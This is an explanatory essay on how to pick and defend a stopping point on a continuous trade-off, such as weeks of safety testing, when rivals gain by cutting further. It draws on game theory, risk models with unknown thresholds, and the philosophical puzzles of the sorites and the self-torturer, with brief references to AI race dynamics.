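# Choosing a Stopping Point on a Continuous Trade-off When Competitors Push Further

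## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Many practical choices involve picking a point on a scale. A manufacturer decides how long to test a product, a government decides how low to set a tax, and an AI company decides how fast to build its next model. The point they pick is the *setting*, such as 12 weeks of testing or a tax rate of 15%. Each end of the scale is a *corner*, such as no testing, and most people facing these choices want a setting between the corners.

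Some scales have a *natural stopping point*, a setting where something changes in kind. Someone chilling water to make ice, for example, can stop at the temperature where it freezes. Testing time mostly has no such point. The ninth week of a test looks much like the eighth, so a manager may struggle to explain why the test ends after nine weeks rather than eight or ten. Choosing a stopping point is harder when rivals gain by going further, because there is then always a reason to move from the chosen setting. A *race to the bottom* is a competition in which each party keeps relaxing its standard to gain on the others, until all of them are worse off than they would have been under a shared standard.

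In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits on self-improving AI among five principles for legislation.

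### The argument from one small step

Picture a firm that has always tested its product for 12 weeks and now has a rival that releases sooner. Someone at the firm proposes cutting a week. The argument that causes the trouble goes like this:

1. Cutting one week is acceptable, because the firm has to keep up and a single week makes little difference to safety.
2. Once that week is gone, the same reason supports cutting the next one.
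3. Nowhere on the scale does the reason stop applying.
4. So either every cut is acceptable, down to no testing at all, or the first cut was already wrong.

Most people would like to say that losing one week is fine and losing all 12 is not. To answer the argument, they have to say where between one and 12 weeks the loss stops being fine, and why there.

Much of the problem's difficulty comes from competition. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe the mechanism in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, for AI companies racing to build similar systems. A company that spends less on safety in order to move faster improves its expected place in the race. This worsens its competitors' expected places, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety spending. Once they do, the first company has lost its lead, has a thinner safety programme than before, and has the same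 reason to cut again.

Still, the argument can go wrong in several places. One is the claim that the same reason supports each further step. The wish to keep up may well stay the same, but it has to be weighed against what each step gives up. If the first week of testing cut held mostly repeat checks and the tenth held the only test for some serious fault, cutting the tenth loses far more than cutting the first, and a reason strong enough to justify the first cut may be too weak to justify the tenth.

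A scale can have a best stopping point even if nothing changes in kind along it, just as a smooth hill has a highest point without a ledge or marker near the top. Even when nobody can find the best point, some points may still be better than others. A person can be sure that 11 weeks is enough and that one week is too little without being able to name the shortest length that is enough.

Competitors may not need to keep up, either. Askell and colleagues assume that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they grant that this may be false in AI, where a late entrant can learn from the leader's research and from a more clearly defined market. They also note that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though time to market matters a great deal to them. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability law and market pressure make those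 companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products, which raises the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. When a *common rule* (a setting that binds every competitor at once) forbids the next cut, a company can no longer justify making it by saying that a rival will.

Amodei goes further, arguing that competition can raise standards as well as lower them. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own firm's influence, so it deserves some caution, and he also calls the race to the bottom "very real". But it counts against the assumption that keeping up with competitors always means relaxing standards.

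The firm could also accept that the first cut was wrong and keep the full 12 weeks. This is consistent and sometimes right, but somebody also had to choose 12, and the same argument applies in the other direction. If the twelfth week was worth the delay, a thirteenth may be too. Returning to 12 weeks settles the matter only if there was a reason to prefer 12 to the numbers near it.

### What "defensible" can mean

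Suppose the firm settles on 10 weeks and a manager calls that defensible. She could be claiming that 10 weeks is best, meaning that no other length would serve the firm's aims better. An *interior optimum* is a best setting between the corners, at the point where the next step would lose as much as it gains. To claim that 10 weeks is one, she needs a fair idea of what the firm gives up for each week of testing and what that week prevents.

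The manager could be making a weaker claim: that there are good reasons to test for somewhere between eight and 12 weeks, but choosing 10 within that range is a convention. Similarly, there are good reasons not to set the voting age at five or 40, but nobody can show that 18 is better than 18 and a half. If a colleague asks why the firm didn't pick nine weeks, the manager can reply that nine would have been just as good, but the firm had to pick a number.

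Or she could mean that the firm can keep the setting under pressure, so that the test will still run for 10 weeks when the rival releases early, investors complain, or a colleague asks to cut just one week. This is a claim about what people will do, and it can be true of a setting that has few other merits.

A setting can pass one of these tests and fail another. Two firms might both do best under some shared length of testing that neither can hold, because each would profit by testing slightly less. Or every firm in a market might have settled on two weeks of testing, with none able to gain by changing on its own. That setting holds very well but may still be far too short. A rule against any cut in testing is easy to state and check, which helps a firm keep it, but the firm may be paying for weeks of testing that find nothing.

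The argument from one small step is persuasive partly because it mixes these meanings. "Why 10 and not nine?" sounds like a demand for proof that 10 is best, and the manager can fairly decline to give one. But she has admitted that nine would have been no worse, and now a rival is giving her a reason to prefer it. A number that is fine as one choice within a range may be hard to keep, because other numbers in the range are fine too.

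Askell and colleagues note that responsible development "comes in degrees" but treat it as all or nothing. In their terms, a company has developed a system responsibly if most people would consider the risks tolerable and the evidence behind the risk estimates acceptable. Companies cooperate when they keep up some acceptable level of investment in responsible development. This simplification is sensible for a paper about why companies fail to cooperate, but it leaves open which level to choose and what to say to someone who proposes a slightly lower one.

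### Two firms and a 12-week test

A small invented example makes the ideas easier to handle. Two firms sell competing products, and each starts with a 12-week safety test. Each decides how many weeks to cut, from 0 (run the whole test) to 12 (skip it). Call one firm's cut x_i and its rival's cut x_j. The firm's payoff, in millions of dollars, is:

x_i + 2(x_i − x_j) − ¼(x_i² + x_j²)

The opening x_i is revenue from earlier release. Each week cut brings in 1 million, whatever the rival does.

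The middle term, 2(x_i − x_j), represents customers taken from the rival. A firm gains 2 million for every week its cut exceeds the other's and loses 2 million for every week its cut falls short. The term is zero when both firms cut by the same amount. One firm's gain is the other's loss, so the term cancels out of the sum of their payoffs.

The last part is the firm's share of the harm that both firms' cuts cause through recalls, lawsuits, and buyers losing trust in this whole type of product. The cuts are squared, so harm grows faster than the cuts do. A two-week cut costs the firm 1 million in harm, and a four-week cut costs it 4 million. Each cut also costs the rival the same amount, which the firm has no financial reason to care about.

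If one firm cuts two weeks and the other cuts none, the first gets 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 million and the second gets 0 − 4 − 1 = −5 million.

The formula has no jump at any particular week, so the scale has no natural stopping point. It also includes only the two firms' own gains and losses. Askell and colleagues point out that a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its buyer, and that companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harm. Anyone judging the two firms on the public's behalf would also have to count the harm to others.

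### Terms from economics and game theory

The *marginal* benefit of a step is the benefit that step alone adds, and its marginal cost is the cost that step alone adds. In the example, the first week a firm cuts adds 0.25 million to its harm and the twelfth adds 5.75 million, while each week adds 1 million in revenue. These figures make precise the reply that the same reason need not carry the same weight at every step. Askell and colleagues also reason in marginal terms. They argue that a company will not invest in responsible development past the point where the next dollar would return more elsewhere, and that a racing company reaches that point sooner because a race makes speed more valuable.

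Game theory studies choices in which the best action for one agent depends on what she expects others to do (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Game Theory*). A firm's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what its rival does, such as making a cut of four weeks. An *equilibrium* (or Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Each party is then playing a best response to the others, but the outcome may not be good for any of them.

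The *prisoner's dilemma* is the standard example of an equilibrium that is bad for everyone in it. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each a deal. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

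The two firms face the same structure if they can choose only between keeping the full test and cutting four weeks. Each cell gives firm A's payoff first, then firm B's, in millions:

| | B keeps the full test | B cuts four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the full test** | 0, 0 | −12, 8 |
| **A cuts four weeks** | 8, −12 | −4, −4 |

A does better by cutting its test whether B keeps its own (8 against 0) or cuts it (−4 against −12). The same is true for B, so both cut, and each loses 4 million when both could have broken even by keeping their tests.

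People don't always play the way this reasoning predicts. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who are usually credited with discovering the dilemma, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. The players did not always defect (the equivalent of confessing, or cutting). Nash commented that this showed nothing about what would be rational in a single round. Repetition matters because players can respond in later rounds to what the other player did earlier.

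A table with two options also leaves out what makes these choices hard, since a firm can cut by one week, five, or half a week. More options can change the result. In the two-option dilemma, defecting is the best choice whatever the other player does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a three-option game in which that is no longer true, although mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. In another of its games, each player may decline to play, for a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. The four-week table therefore shows that the firms have a problem, but not how many weeks they would end up cutting if they could choose any number.

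The last term is *focal point*, which means an option that parties converge on when several would do, because each expects the others to notice it. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in 1960 with puzzles such as where to meet a stranger in New York when the two of you can't communicate. Many people answer Grand Central Station, and it works because so many others would choose it too. On a scale, round numbers and existing levels can be focal points, and the 12 weeks that both firms already test for is an obvious candidate.

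Schelling argued that focal points matter even when the parties can talk, because talks can come down to a last-second final offer, and each side then has to guess what the other will accept. A research summary from the American Economic Association describes an experiment in which pairs of players had 90 seconds to claim disks of different value. The results were mixed. In many pairs, both players held out for the most valuable disk until one gave way just before time ran out. But in one unbalanced layout, the left-hand player earned 10% more on average over 72 matches, although the advantage was only psychological. The effect was modest and came from a single game, though it did appear between players whose interests conflicted. A focal point can help two firms agree on a number, but it doesn't change their payoffs. A firm that expects its rival to stay at the full 12 weeks still makes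 8 million by cutting four weeks.

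## Finding out whether a best setting exists

To see what competition changes, it helps to know what the firms would do without it. Suppose one owner buys both firms in the 12-week example and cuts the same number of weeks, x, from each test. With equal cuts, neither firm takes customers from the other. Each still earns 1 million for every week cut. It also bears harm of ¼x² from its own cut and another ¼x² from the other firm's, so the payoff per firm, in millions of dollars, is:

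x − x²/2

Once the owner has cut x weeks, cutting further adds harm at a rate of x million per week. After half a week the rate is 0.5 million, which is less than the 1 million a week she gains, so she should keep cutting. After two weeks the rate is 2 million, so she has cut too much. The two rates are equal at one week, so her best choice is to run an 11-week test at each firm, and each firm then makes 0.5 million. Eleven weeks is the best length even though nothing about the testing changes in kind at that point.

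In practice she won't have the formula, but at any test length she can ask whether cutting one more day would gain more than it loses, and whether adding a day back would. If neither would, and the payoff has only one peak, she has found the best setting.

### When the answer is an end of the scale

The method works here because harm per week rises while the gain per week stays the same. It would also work if the gain per week fell, for instance if the first week of earlier release caught the holiday season and later weeks added little. In general, it works when the net gain from each further step keeps shrinking and turns negative before the end of the scale.

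The harm from each extra week cut can often be expected to rise, because a sensible owner drops the least useful tests first and each cut removes something more valuable than the last. If harm instead stays at h million for every week cut, the payoff is a straight line, (1 − h)x. At h = 0.9, each week cut gains 0.1 million, so the owner does best to skip testing entirely. At h = 1.1, each week cut loses 0.1 million, so she should keep all 12 weeks. A modest change in the estimate of harm moves the best choice from one end of the range to the other. Economists call a best choice at either end a *corner solution*.

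In this straight-line case, the argument from one small step is sound. If the first week is worth cutting, then the twelfth is equally worth cutting, for the same reason.

Rising harm doesn't guarantee a best setting between the extremes either. In the owner's formula, the rate of harm reaches 12 million per week by the end of the scale. If each week of earlier release brought in 15 million, the gain from cutting each week would always exceed the harm, and she would skip the test. If cutting the first day already did more harm than good, she would keep the full 12 weeks.

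Sometimes most of the harm comes at the start. A test for wear may need the full 12 weeks, so the firm loses that test when it cuts the first day, and later cuts do less damage. Suppose cutting x weeks does 3√x million of harm, which is 3 million for the first week but only about 10.4 million for all 12. The gain and harm from a further step now match at a cut of 2.25 weeks, but the firm loses 2.25 million there, the worst result on the scale. Keeping the full test breaks even, and dropping it entirely makes about 1.6 million. An owner who checked only that the next step cost as much as it gained could therefore stop at the worst possible place. She also has to check that the payoff falls on both sides of that point, and compare the payoff there with the payoffs at the two ends.

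### Small errors near the peak

Here is what the owner's original formula, x − x²/2, gives at several settings:

| Weeks cut | Payoff per firm (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.495 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | −12 |
| 12 | −60 |

Missing the best setting by a tenth of a week costs each firm 5,000 dollars, or 1% of what it could have made, and missing it by five weeks costs each firm 12.5 million dollars. The loss in millions of dollars is half the square of the error in weeks, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. Small errors cost little because the gain and the cost of another small step nearly cancel close to the best setting.

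Real trade-offs can be flatter than this. In *Flat-earth economics* (Pannell Discussions, 2006), David Pannell of the University of Western Australia gives the example of farmers spreading lime on acidic soil. The most profitable rate was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any rate from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes came within 5% of the highest payoff. He doubts that 2.7 is the true optimum, because such curves involve measurement errors and guesswork. A farmer can choose a rate within that range based on other things, such as risk or available cash, but spreading two to four tonnes is still far better than spreading none.

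Psychologists ran into the same fact in research on perception, where they often pay subjects for accurate answers to encourage careful responses. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, argued that these payments give subjects little guidance, because a fairly large shift in the point a subject chooses on a continuum barely changes her expected earnings. They remarked that researchers had rediscovered such flat peaks "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

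Flatness mostly helps someone who has to defend a setting. The owner can't show that an 11-week test beats one of 10 weeks and six days, but she doesn't need to, since the two are almost equally good. She can still show that 11 weeks is far better than six. But anyone pressing for one more small step can truthfully say that it does very little harm, and a series of such steps can add up to a large change.

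Even near a flat peak, a small percentage loss can matter. One per cent of a very large sum is still a lot of money, and if the harm is injuries rather than dollars, people may care a lot about a small percentage increase. A flat peak also doesn't protect against a bad estimate of where the peak is. If harm is really twice what the owner thinks, the best cut is half a week, and the one-week cut she chose produces no net gain.

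### A danger at an unknown point

So far we have assumed that harm grows smoothly. But people often fear that disaster lies at some unknown point on the scale. For example, there might be a test length below which the firm will miss a ruinous fault.

Suppose the danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere in the 12 weeks. Each week cut gains 1 million. If the cut reaches the danger point, the firm forfeits all its gains and loses a further L million. A cut of x weeks then has an x/12 chance of causing the disaster, and the expected payoff (the average over the possible outcomes, allowing for how likely each is) is:

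x(1 − x/12) − Lx/12

The best cut is x = 6 − L/2. If the disaster costs nothing beyond the forfeited gains (L = 0), the owner should cut six weeks and accept an even chance of losing everything she has gained. If L = 4, she should cut four weeks and accept a one-in-three chance of disaster, because the disaster costs her only 4 million on top of the lost gains. Once L reaches 12, she should cut nothing.

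That calculation has the owner choosing the whole cut in advance. She might prefer to go a week at a time and see what happens. With L = 4, her choices look like this:

| Weeks cut safely so far | Chance that the next week brings disaster | Expected gain from the next week (millions) | Expected loss from the next week (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 12 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 in 9 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
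| 4 | 1 in 8 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1 in 4 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 11 | certain | 0 | 15.00 |

She cuts the fourth week but not the fifth, as she would have planned at the start. The danger has to lie somewhere, so each safe cut leaves one fewer place it could be. After x safe cuts, the chance that the next one brings disaster rises to 1/(12 − x). She also has more to lose, because the gains she would forfeit have grown. Four safe cuts therefore make a fifth more likely to bring disaster, though a colleague might take them as evidence that it must be fine.

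Psychologists use a game with the same structure to measure risk-taking. A player pumps up a simulated balloon and earns a little for each pump, but loses that balloon's earnings if it bursts. *Relationship of the balloon analog risk task to neurocognitive impairment* describes a version in which the chance of bursting on pump i is 1/(129 − i), which is less than 1% on the first pump and certain on the 128th. The player loses nothing else when a balloon bursts, so L = 0, and the best plan is again to stop halfway, at 64 pumps.

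Most people stop well short of that. Seaman, Stillman and colleagues (2015) report in *Risky decision-making is associated with residential choice in healthy older adults* that younger adults typically pump about half the best number. They gave 46 older adults 30 balloons each. On balloons that didn't burst, those living independently averaged about 34 pumps and those in a retirement community about 24. The peak is fairly flat here too, so a player who always stopped at 34 could expect about 78% of the highest possible earnings.

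Players also seem to misunderstand how the risk changes. According to *Modeling behavior in a clinically diagnostic sequential risk-taking task*, their behaviour best fits a model in which they treat the chance of a burst as the same on every pump, although it actually rises. That mistake does little damage in a game where most people stop early and play for small sums. But a firm that made the same mistake would see no reason to treat the ninth week of cuts as more dangerous than the first.

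An owner who can learn as she goes may still do best to choose one cut and keep it, rather than start small and edge upwards. *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) examines a similar problem, in which a user leaves for good once pushed past an unknown threshold. The best policy is one constant level from the start, however the decision-maker weighs later rewards against immediate ones. To see why, suppose the firm earns x million in every round that it keeps a cut of x weeks, until a disaster ends its business. If it never reverses a cut, it earns money in a given round only if the danger lies beyond that round's cut. Its expected payoff in each round is therefore the size of the cut times the chance that the danger lies beyond it. The same cut maximizes that payoff in every round, so the firm would only lose money by working up to it slowly.

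All of this depends on how likely the danger is to be in each place. If every week cut carried the same 1-in-12 chance of disaster regardless of the past, the owner could learn nothing about the next week from a safe record. With L = 4, she would still stop because of what she stood to lose, but after cutting seven weeks instead of four. The review *Adaptations of the balloon analog risk task for neuroimaging settings* counts 57 studies in which the chance of a burst rises in the way described above and six in which it stays constant.

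A safe record can even make the next cut look less risky. Suppose each week cut carries the same risk, either 1% or 20%, and the owner thinks the two equally likely. Her estimate for the first week is 10.5%. After she cuts four weeks without harm, the lower figure seems more likely, and her estimate for the fifth falls to about 7%.

There may also be no danger point. If the owner gives that an even chance and keeps her other assumptions, the risk from the next week still rises, but only from 1 in 24 at the start to 1 in 20 after four safe weeks. Her best cut goes from four weeks to ten. So a colleague who wants to continue after four safe weeks may have a case, but needs a reason to think that the danger is unlikely to exist or that the risk per week is low. If the danger is certain to exist and equally likely to be anywhere, the safe weeks alone are not such a reason.

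Climate economists face a much larger version of this problem, because warming may trigger an abrupt and irreversible change in the climate at an unknown temperature. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, modeled a policymaker who learns about the threshold by seeing how the climate responds in each period, much as the owner learns from each safe week. In their simulations, the possibility of tipping raised the best carbon tax, increasingly so over time, and lowered the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. Tipping in their model leaves the policymaker with a changed climate to manage, whereas the owner's disaster wipes out everything she has gained. Still, their result shows that an unknown and irreversible danger can make it best to stop sooner on the same scale without making either extreme the best choice.

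The policymaker may not know the odds of tipping. Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Ambiguous tipping points*, found that the best carbon tax rises further if the policymaker dislikes unknown odds more than known ones.

Some parts of the climate respond slowly, so warming can pass a critical level some time before the change becomes visible. The delay may leave time to turn back, but it also makes an absence of trouble weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a product fault takes a year to appear, an owner who cuts another week every month will count several weeks as safe before she has any evidence about them.

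### Harms without an agreed price

All these calculations put gains and harms in the same units, and many people will object to that. If a shorter test misses a fault in a product and the fault kills someone, they may say that no amount of revenue should be weighed against that death.

The objection has force, but a firm that refuses to put a dollar value on a life still has to decide how long to test. A 12-week test also misses some faults, and a thirteenth week would catch a few of them, so a firm that stops at 12 weeks accepts some risk to people in return for an earlier release. It could instead set a ceiling on the chance of a fatal fault and run the shortest test that stays below it. This avoids the dollar value, but the firm then has to defend its choice of ceiling, which could also be set higher or lower.

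People who agree to weigh harm against gain may still disagree about how much weight harm should get. Suppose everyone with a say in the owner's decision gives harm between half and twice the weight it has in her formula. The best cut is then anywhere from half a week to two weeks, depending on whom she asks, and further calculation won't settle the disagreement. But they all agree that the first half-week is worth cutting and that going beyond two weeks loses more than it gains, so they can rule out both the full 12-week test and a six-week cut.

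The exact size of a disaster can also matter less than people expect. In the hidden-danger example, one person may put the further loss at 12 million and another may say no amount of money could make up for it. Both will tell the owner not to cut at all, so she doesn't have to decide which of them is right.

This approach helps less as the disagreement widens. Suppose one person gives harm a twentieth of the weight it has in the owner's formula, and so would choose to skip the test, while another gives harm so much weight that even cutting the test by a few hours seems too much. Then there is no part of the scale that both would reject, and they would have to argue about the weights themselves.

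## When every small step looks worth taking

The owner of the two firms could find her best cut because she knew how much harm cutting each further week would do. If she cuts in small enough steps, she may not be able to see any harm from a single step. A 12-week test runs for 2,016 hours, and skipping one of them makes no difference that a firm could detect in its products. At 1 million dollars a week, releasing an hour sooner brings in almost 6,000 dollars. Skipping the next hour therefore looks just as worthwhile when 20 hours remain as when 2,000 do.

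### Heaps of sand

Philosophers call this kind of argument the *sorites* paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. So 9,999 grains make a heap, and so do 9,998. Repeating the reasoning often enough leads to the conclusion that five grains make a heap, which is obviously false.

The doubtful premise is that one grain never makes the difference. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on vague projects, the Self-Torturer, and the sorites*, sorts theories of vagueness into two broad camps. One camp thinks that people's use of the word "heap" has never fixed an exact minimum number of grains, so it is indeterminate which grain makes the difference. The other thinks there is an exact minimum but nobody knows it. Both agree that the premise can't be true of every number of grains. A few philosophers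 accept the premise but deny that we may chain so many small inferences together.

On any of these views, heaps can differ from other piles without a sharp boundary between them, and so can tests that are long enough from tests that are too short.

Someone choosing a setting has to stop somewhere and can't just call a case borderline, as they could when describing a pile of sand. Elson borrows an example from Richard Tuck, in which a shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. One stone fewer never seems to matter, so he keeps putting off starting and ends the day without a cairn. In Elson's exact version, a cairn takes 15 stones and is worth 200 units to the shepherd. He has 10 hours, and each stone takes half an hour, in which he gives up 4 units of television. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then work until dark, which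 leaves him 140 units better off. If he delays any longer, he loses the cairn. When it is vague how many stones make a cairn, nobody can name the last safe moment to start, but it is still false that he can always delay once more without losing the cairn.

### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a harder case, in which every step brings a real reward. In Quinn (1990), *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, a person we'll call Alice wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. A dial controls the current, with settings numbered from 0 to 1,000. Alice first tries out the settings and finds that she can't feel any difference between neighbouring ones, but she can between settings that are far enough apart.

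Once a week, she may then turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000. She can never turn the dial back down, and she will wear the device for the rest of her life. At setting 1,000, she would have $10 million and be in such pain that she would gladly give all the money back to return to 0.

Alice prefers setting 1 to setting 0, because it feels the same and she is 10,000 dollars richer. For the same reason she prefers 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and so on up to 1,000 over 999. But she also prefers 0 to 1,000, so her preferences run in a circle. They are not *transitive*, because transitivity would require her to prefer A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C. For every setting there is another she prefers, so she has no favourite to choose.

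If each week she compares only the next setting with the present one, she will turn the dial 1,000 times over about 19 years and end in agony, even though she preferred each turn to staying where she was. If she had instead chosen one setting from the whole dial at the start, she would never have picked the last.

Most people will never meet such a machine, but White (2015) points out in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that the general predicament is common. People repeat an act that does little harm each time but significant harm in total. Overeating and putting off work are examples.

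### Choosing a stopping point in advance

Quinn thought that Alice should choose an acceptable stopping point before she starts and keep to it. Suppose she picks setting 25, which brings her $250,000 and only mild discomfort. When she gets there, she will prefer 26. Quinn says she should stop anyway, even though passing up an option she prefers is irrational under standard theories of rational choice. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore grants for the sake of argument that every advance would satisfy Alice's preferences better than staying put, but still holds that advancing is sometimes not what she ought to do.

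If Quinn is right, Alice's choice of 25 is itself a reason for her to stop there, even if 26 would have been just as good.

Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) point out a weakness in this answer in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. In their example, Alice goes on to 26 and stops there for good. She has more money than she planned and can't tell her pain from the pain she planned, so it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

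The philosopher Michael Bratman replies that Alice can reasonably expect to slide all the way to 1,000 if she abandons her plan, because her decision to stop at 25 was her best chance of stopping at all. She would then regret having abandoned it. Tenenbaum and Raffman question this expectation, because the last setting is plainly unacceptable and a rational person therefore has good reason to stop before it, with or without a plan. They make the same objection to Duncan MacIntosh's suggestion that Alice should draw a number at random from a roughly safe region. If she draws 25 and stops at 26, she has still stopped somewhere safe.

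### Are the stepwise preferences a mistake?

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) give another response to Quinn in *Self torture and group beneficence*, arguing that Alice shouldn't prefer every setting to the one before it. As Tenenbaum and Raffman report the argument, Alice tries the settings many times in different orders, describes each as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on, and then counts how often she gave each setting each description. She might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%. Some neighbouring settings must differ in this way, because the two ends of the dial feel very different. Since Alice cares about pain, she should take the higher figure as evidence that the next setting hurts slightly more, even if she can't feel the difference on a given day.

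Voorhoeve and Binmore (2006), in *Transitivity, the Sorites paradox, and similarity-based decision-making*, go further and say that the original story contradicts itself. If setting 0 causes no discomfort and each setting feels exactly like the one before as Alice moves up, then setting 1,000 causes no discomfort either. They compare Alice to a meter that displays only whole kilovolts. Most small increases leave its reading unchanged, but if the charge keeps rising, one of them must move the display from 0 to 1. Two settings may well feel the same when Alice switches back and forth between them, but some step on the way up can still change how she feels.

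If 1,000 steps together do more harm than 10 million dollars can make up for, then the average step does more harm than 10,000 dollars can make up for, so at least some steps are not worth taking for 10,000 dollars. This assumes that the value of the series is the sum of the values of its steps. *The Self-Torturer*, a chapter in *Paradox Lost*, a book on philosophical paradoxes, similarly concludes that an increase in pain that nobody can detect may still outweigh a benefit that anyone can see.

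A firm can't measure the effect of one hour of testing, but it can compare how many faults got past its eight-week and 12-week tests. If the shorter tests let through more faults, then some of the extra hours in the longer tests helped, even though the firm can't tell which.

But even if Alice notices that each step hurts a little more, she could still think that 10,000 dollars is plenty for such a small increase in pain. Voorhoeve and Binmore think she would then be using a shortcut that psychologists have observed in real choices. People who compare two options often ignore any respect in which the options are similar and choose based on the others.

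The shortcut can lead them in a circle. Suppose an employer scores three job candidates for intelligence and experience:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

The employer cares more about intelligence than experience but ignores intelligence differences of a single point. She prefers A to B and B to C, because the two candidates in each pair seem equally intelligent and the first has more experience. But the gap in intelligence between A and C is too big to ignore, so she prefers C to A. When the psychologist Amos Tversky led his subjects to express circular preferences like these and then told them, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

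Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that Alice compare each setting with one far away. For example, she might decide that having 60,000 dollars at setting 0 would leave her as well off as setting 11, with its 110,000 dollars and slight risk of discomfort. She might be willing to pay 50,000 dollars to stay at 0 rather than go to setting 749. Every setting then has a value in dollars, so her ranking of the settings can't be circular. She should avoid valuing neighbouring settings one after the other, because that would tempt her back to the shortcut. She should also check her results against a different starting point, such as setting 1,000.

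These valuations will be rough. They may show that settings near 11 are far better than 749 but not whether 11 is better than 12, so Alice can defend a region of the dial more easily than a single setting.

One of Tenenbaum and Raffman's several objections concerns offers that come only once. They imagine Barry, whose bad back already hurts as much as one of the middle settings would. Scientists offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will worsen his pain by an amount he can't notice. Surely he may accept. But if stepping up from that level of pain is a bad bargain for Alice, it should be a bad bargain for Barry too. Voorhoeve and Binmore could answer that our confidence that he may accept comes from the same shortcut of ignoring the extra pain because it is small. That answer is easier to accept when the person is already in great pain than when he has a mild backache.

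Another objection concerns risk. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each cigarette carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing cancer, whatever the smoker has done before. Smoking twenty a day for 40 years would give her about a 95% chance of cancer. If she also enjoys each cigarette equally, standard theory seems to allow only smoking every cigarette or smoking none, as with the owner whose harm per week never changed. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this too strict, since a person who enjoys a few cigarettes and then quits seems perfectly rational. A defender of the standard theory can reply that smoking those few was a mistake, but one so small that we hardly notice it.

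### Projects with no decisive step

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from projects such as writing a book. No single newspaper article read on a Sunday afternoon will keep an author from finishing her book, but if she reads one whenever she would rather do that than write, she will never finish. Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast this with buying milk on the way home past seven shops. Someone who has walked past six of them has to stop at the seventh, but the author never reaches a moment at which she must write or lose the book.

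They conclude that such a project requires the author to write often enough over the whole period to produce an acceptable book. At any particular moment, it only permits her to write, even if she would rather read. A pattern of conduct can therefore be irrational even though no single act in it is.

Alice has two projects of this sort: making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. She is rational if she stops somewhere that achieves both. This explains why she differs from Barry, who faces one injection rather than a series. It also explains the paper's example of a man who forgets each turn of the dial and has no reason to expect another. He may seem rational at every step even as he ends up in agony. Alice would not seem rational if she did the same, because she knows she is in a series.

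On this account, Alice doesn't need a plan or proof that 25 is better than 26, as long as she stops in time. This helps anyone who has to defend a number, but it gives little help in choosing one. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that there may be no best trade-off between two vague projects and no general procedure for deciding how to revise them when they conflict. A manager who asks whether to refuse this week's cut will often learn only that she is permitted to refuse it.

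*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) questions whether people have such projects, arguing that our interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague. Less pain is always better, so Alice isn't aiming at a vague standard of "relatively pain-free". If that's right, it's still worth looking for a better stopping point after she has found an acceptable one.

Elson argues that the standard theory can handle the puzzle without special permissions. Tenenbaum and Raffman had denied that it is just another sorites, because Alice isn't looking for the point where pain becomes unbearable. She is asking whether a bit more pain is worth the money. Elson replies that this comparison can be vague too. He illustrates it with a precise version in which each payment is worth 5 units to Alice and the cost of the pain is roughly 1.33 raised to the power of the setting. That gives:

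| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.3 | 32.7 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.0 | 32.0 |
| 15 | 75 | 72.1 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 80 | 95.9 | −15.9 |

Here Alice should stop at 10, an ordinary interior optimum. Suppose instead that her feelings don't settle whether each payment is worth 4 units, 6, or something in between. The best setting is then anywhere from 9 to 11. Another turn is clearly worth taking below that range and clearly a mistake above it, but no setting within the range is clearly better than the others. Elson thinks Alice should just pick one, as should the donkey in the old story that starves between two equal bales of hay.

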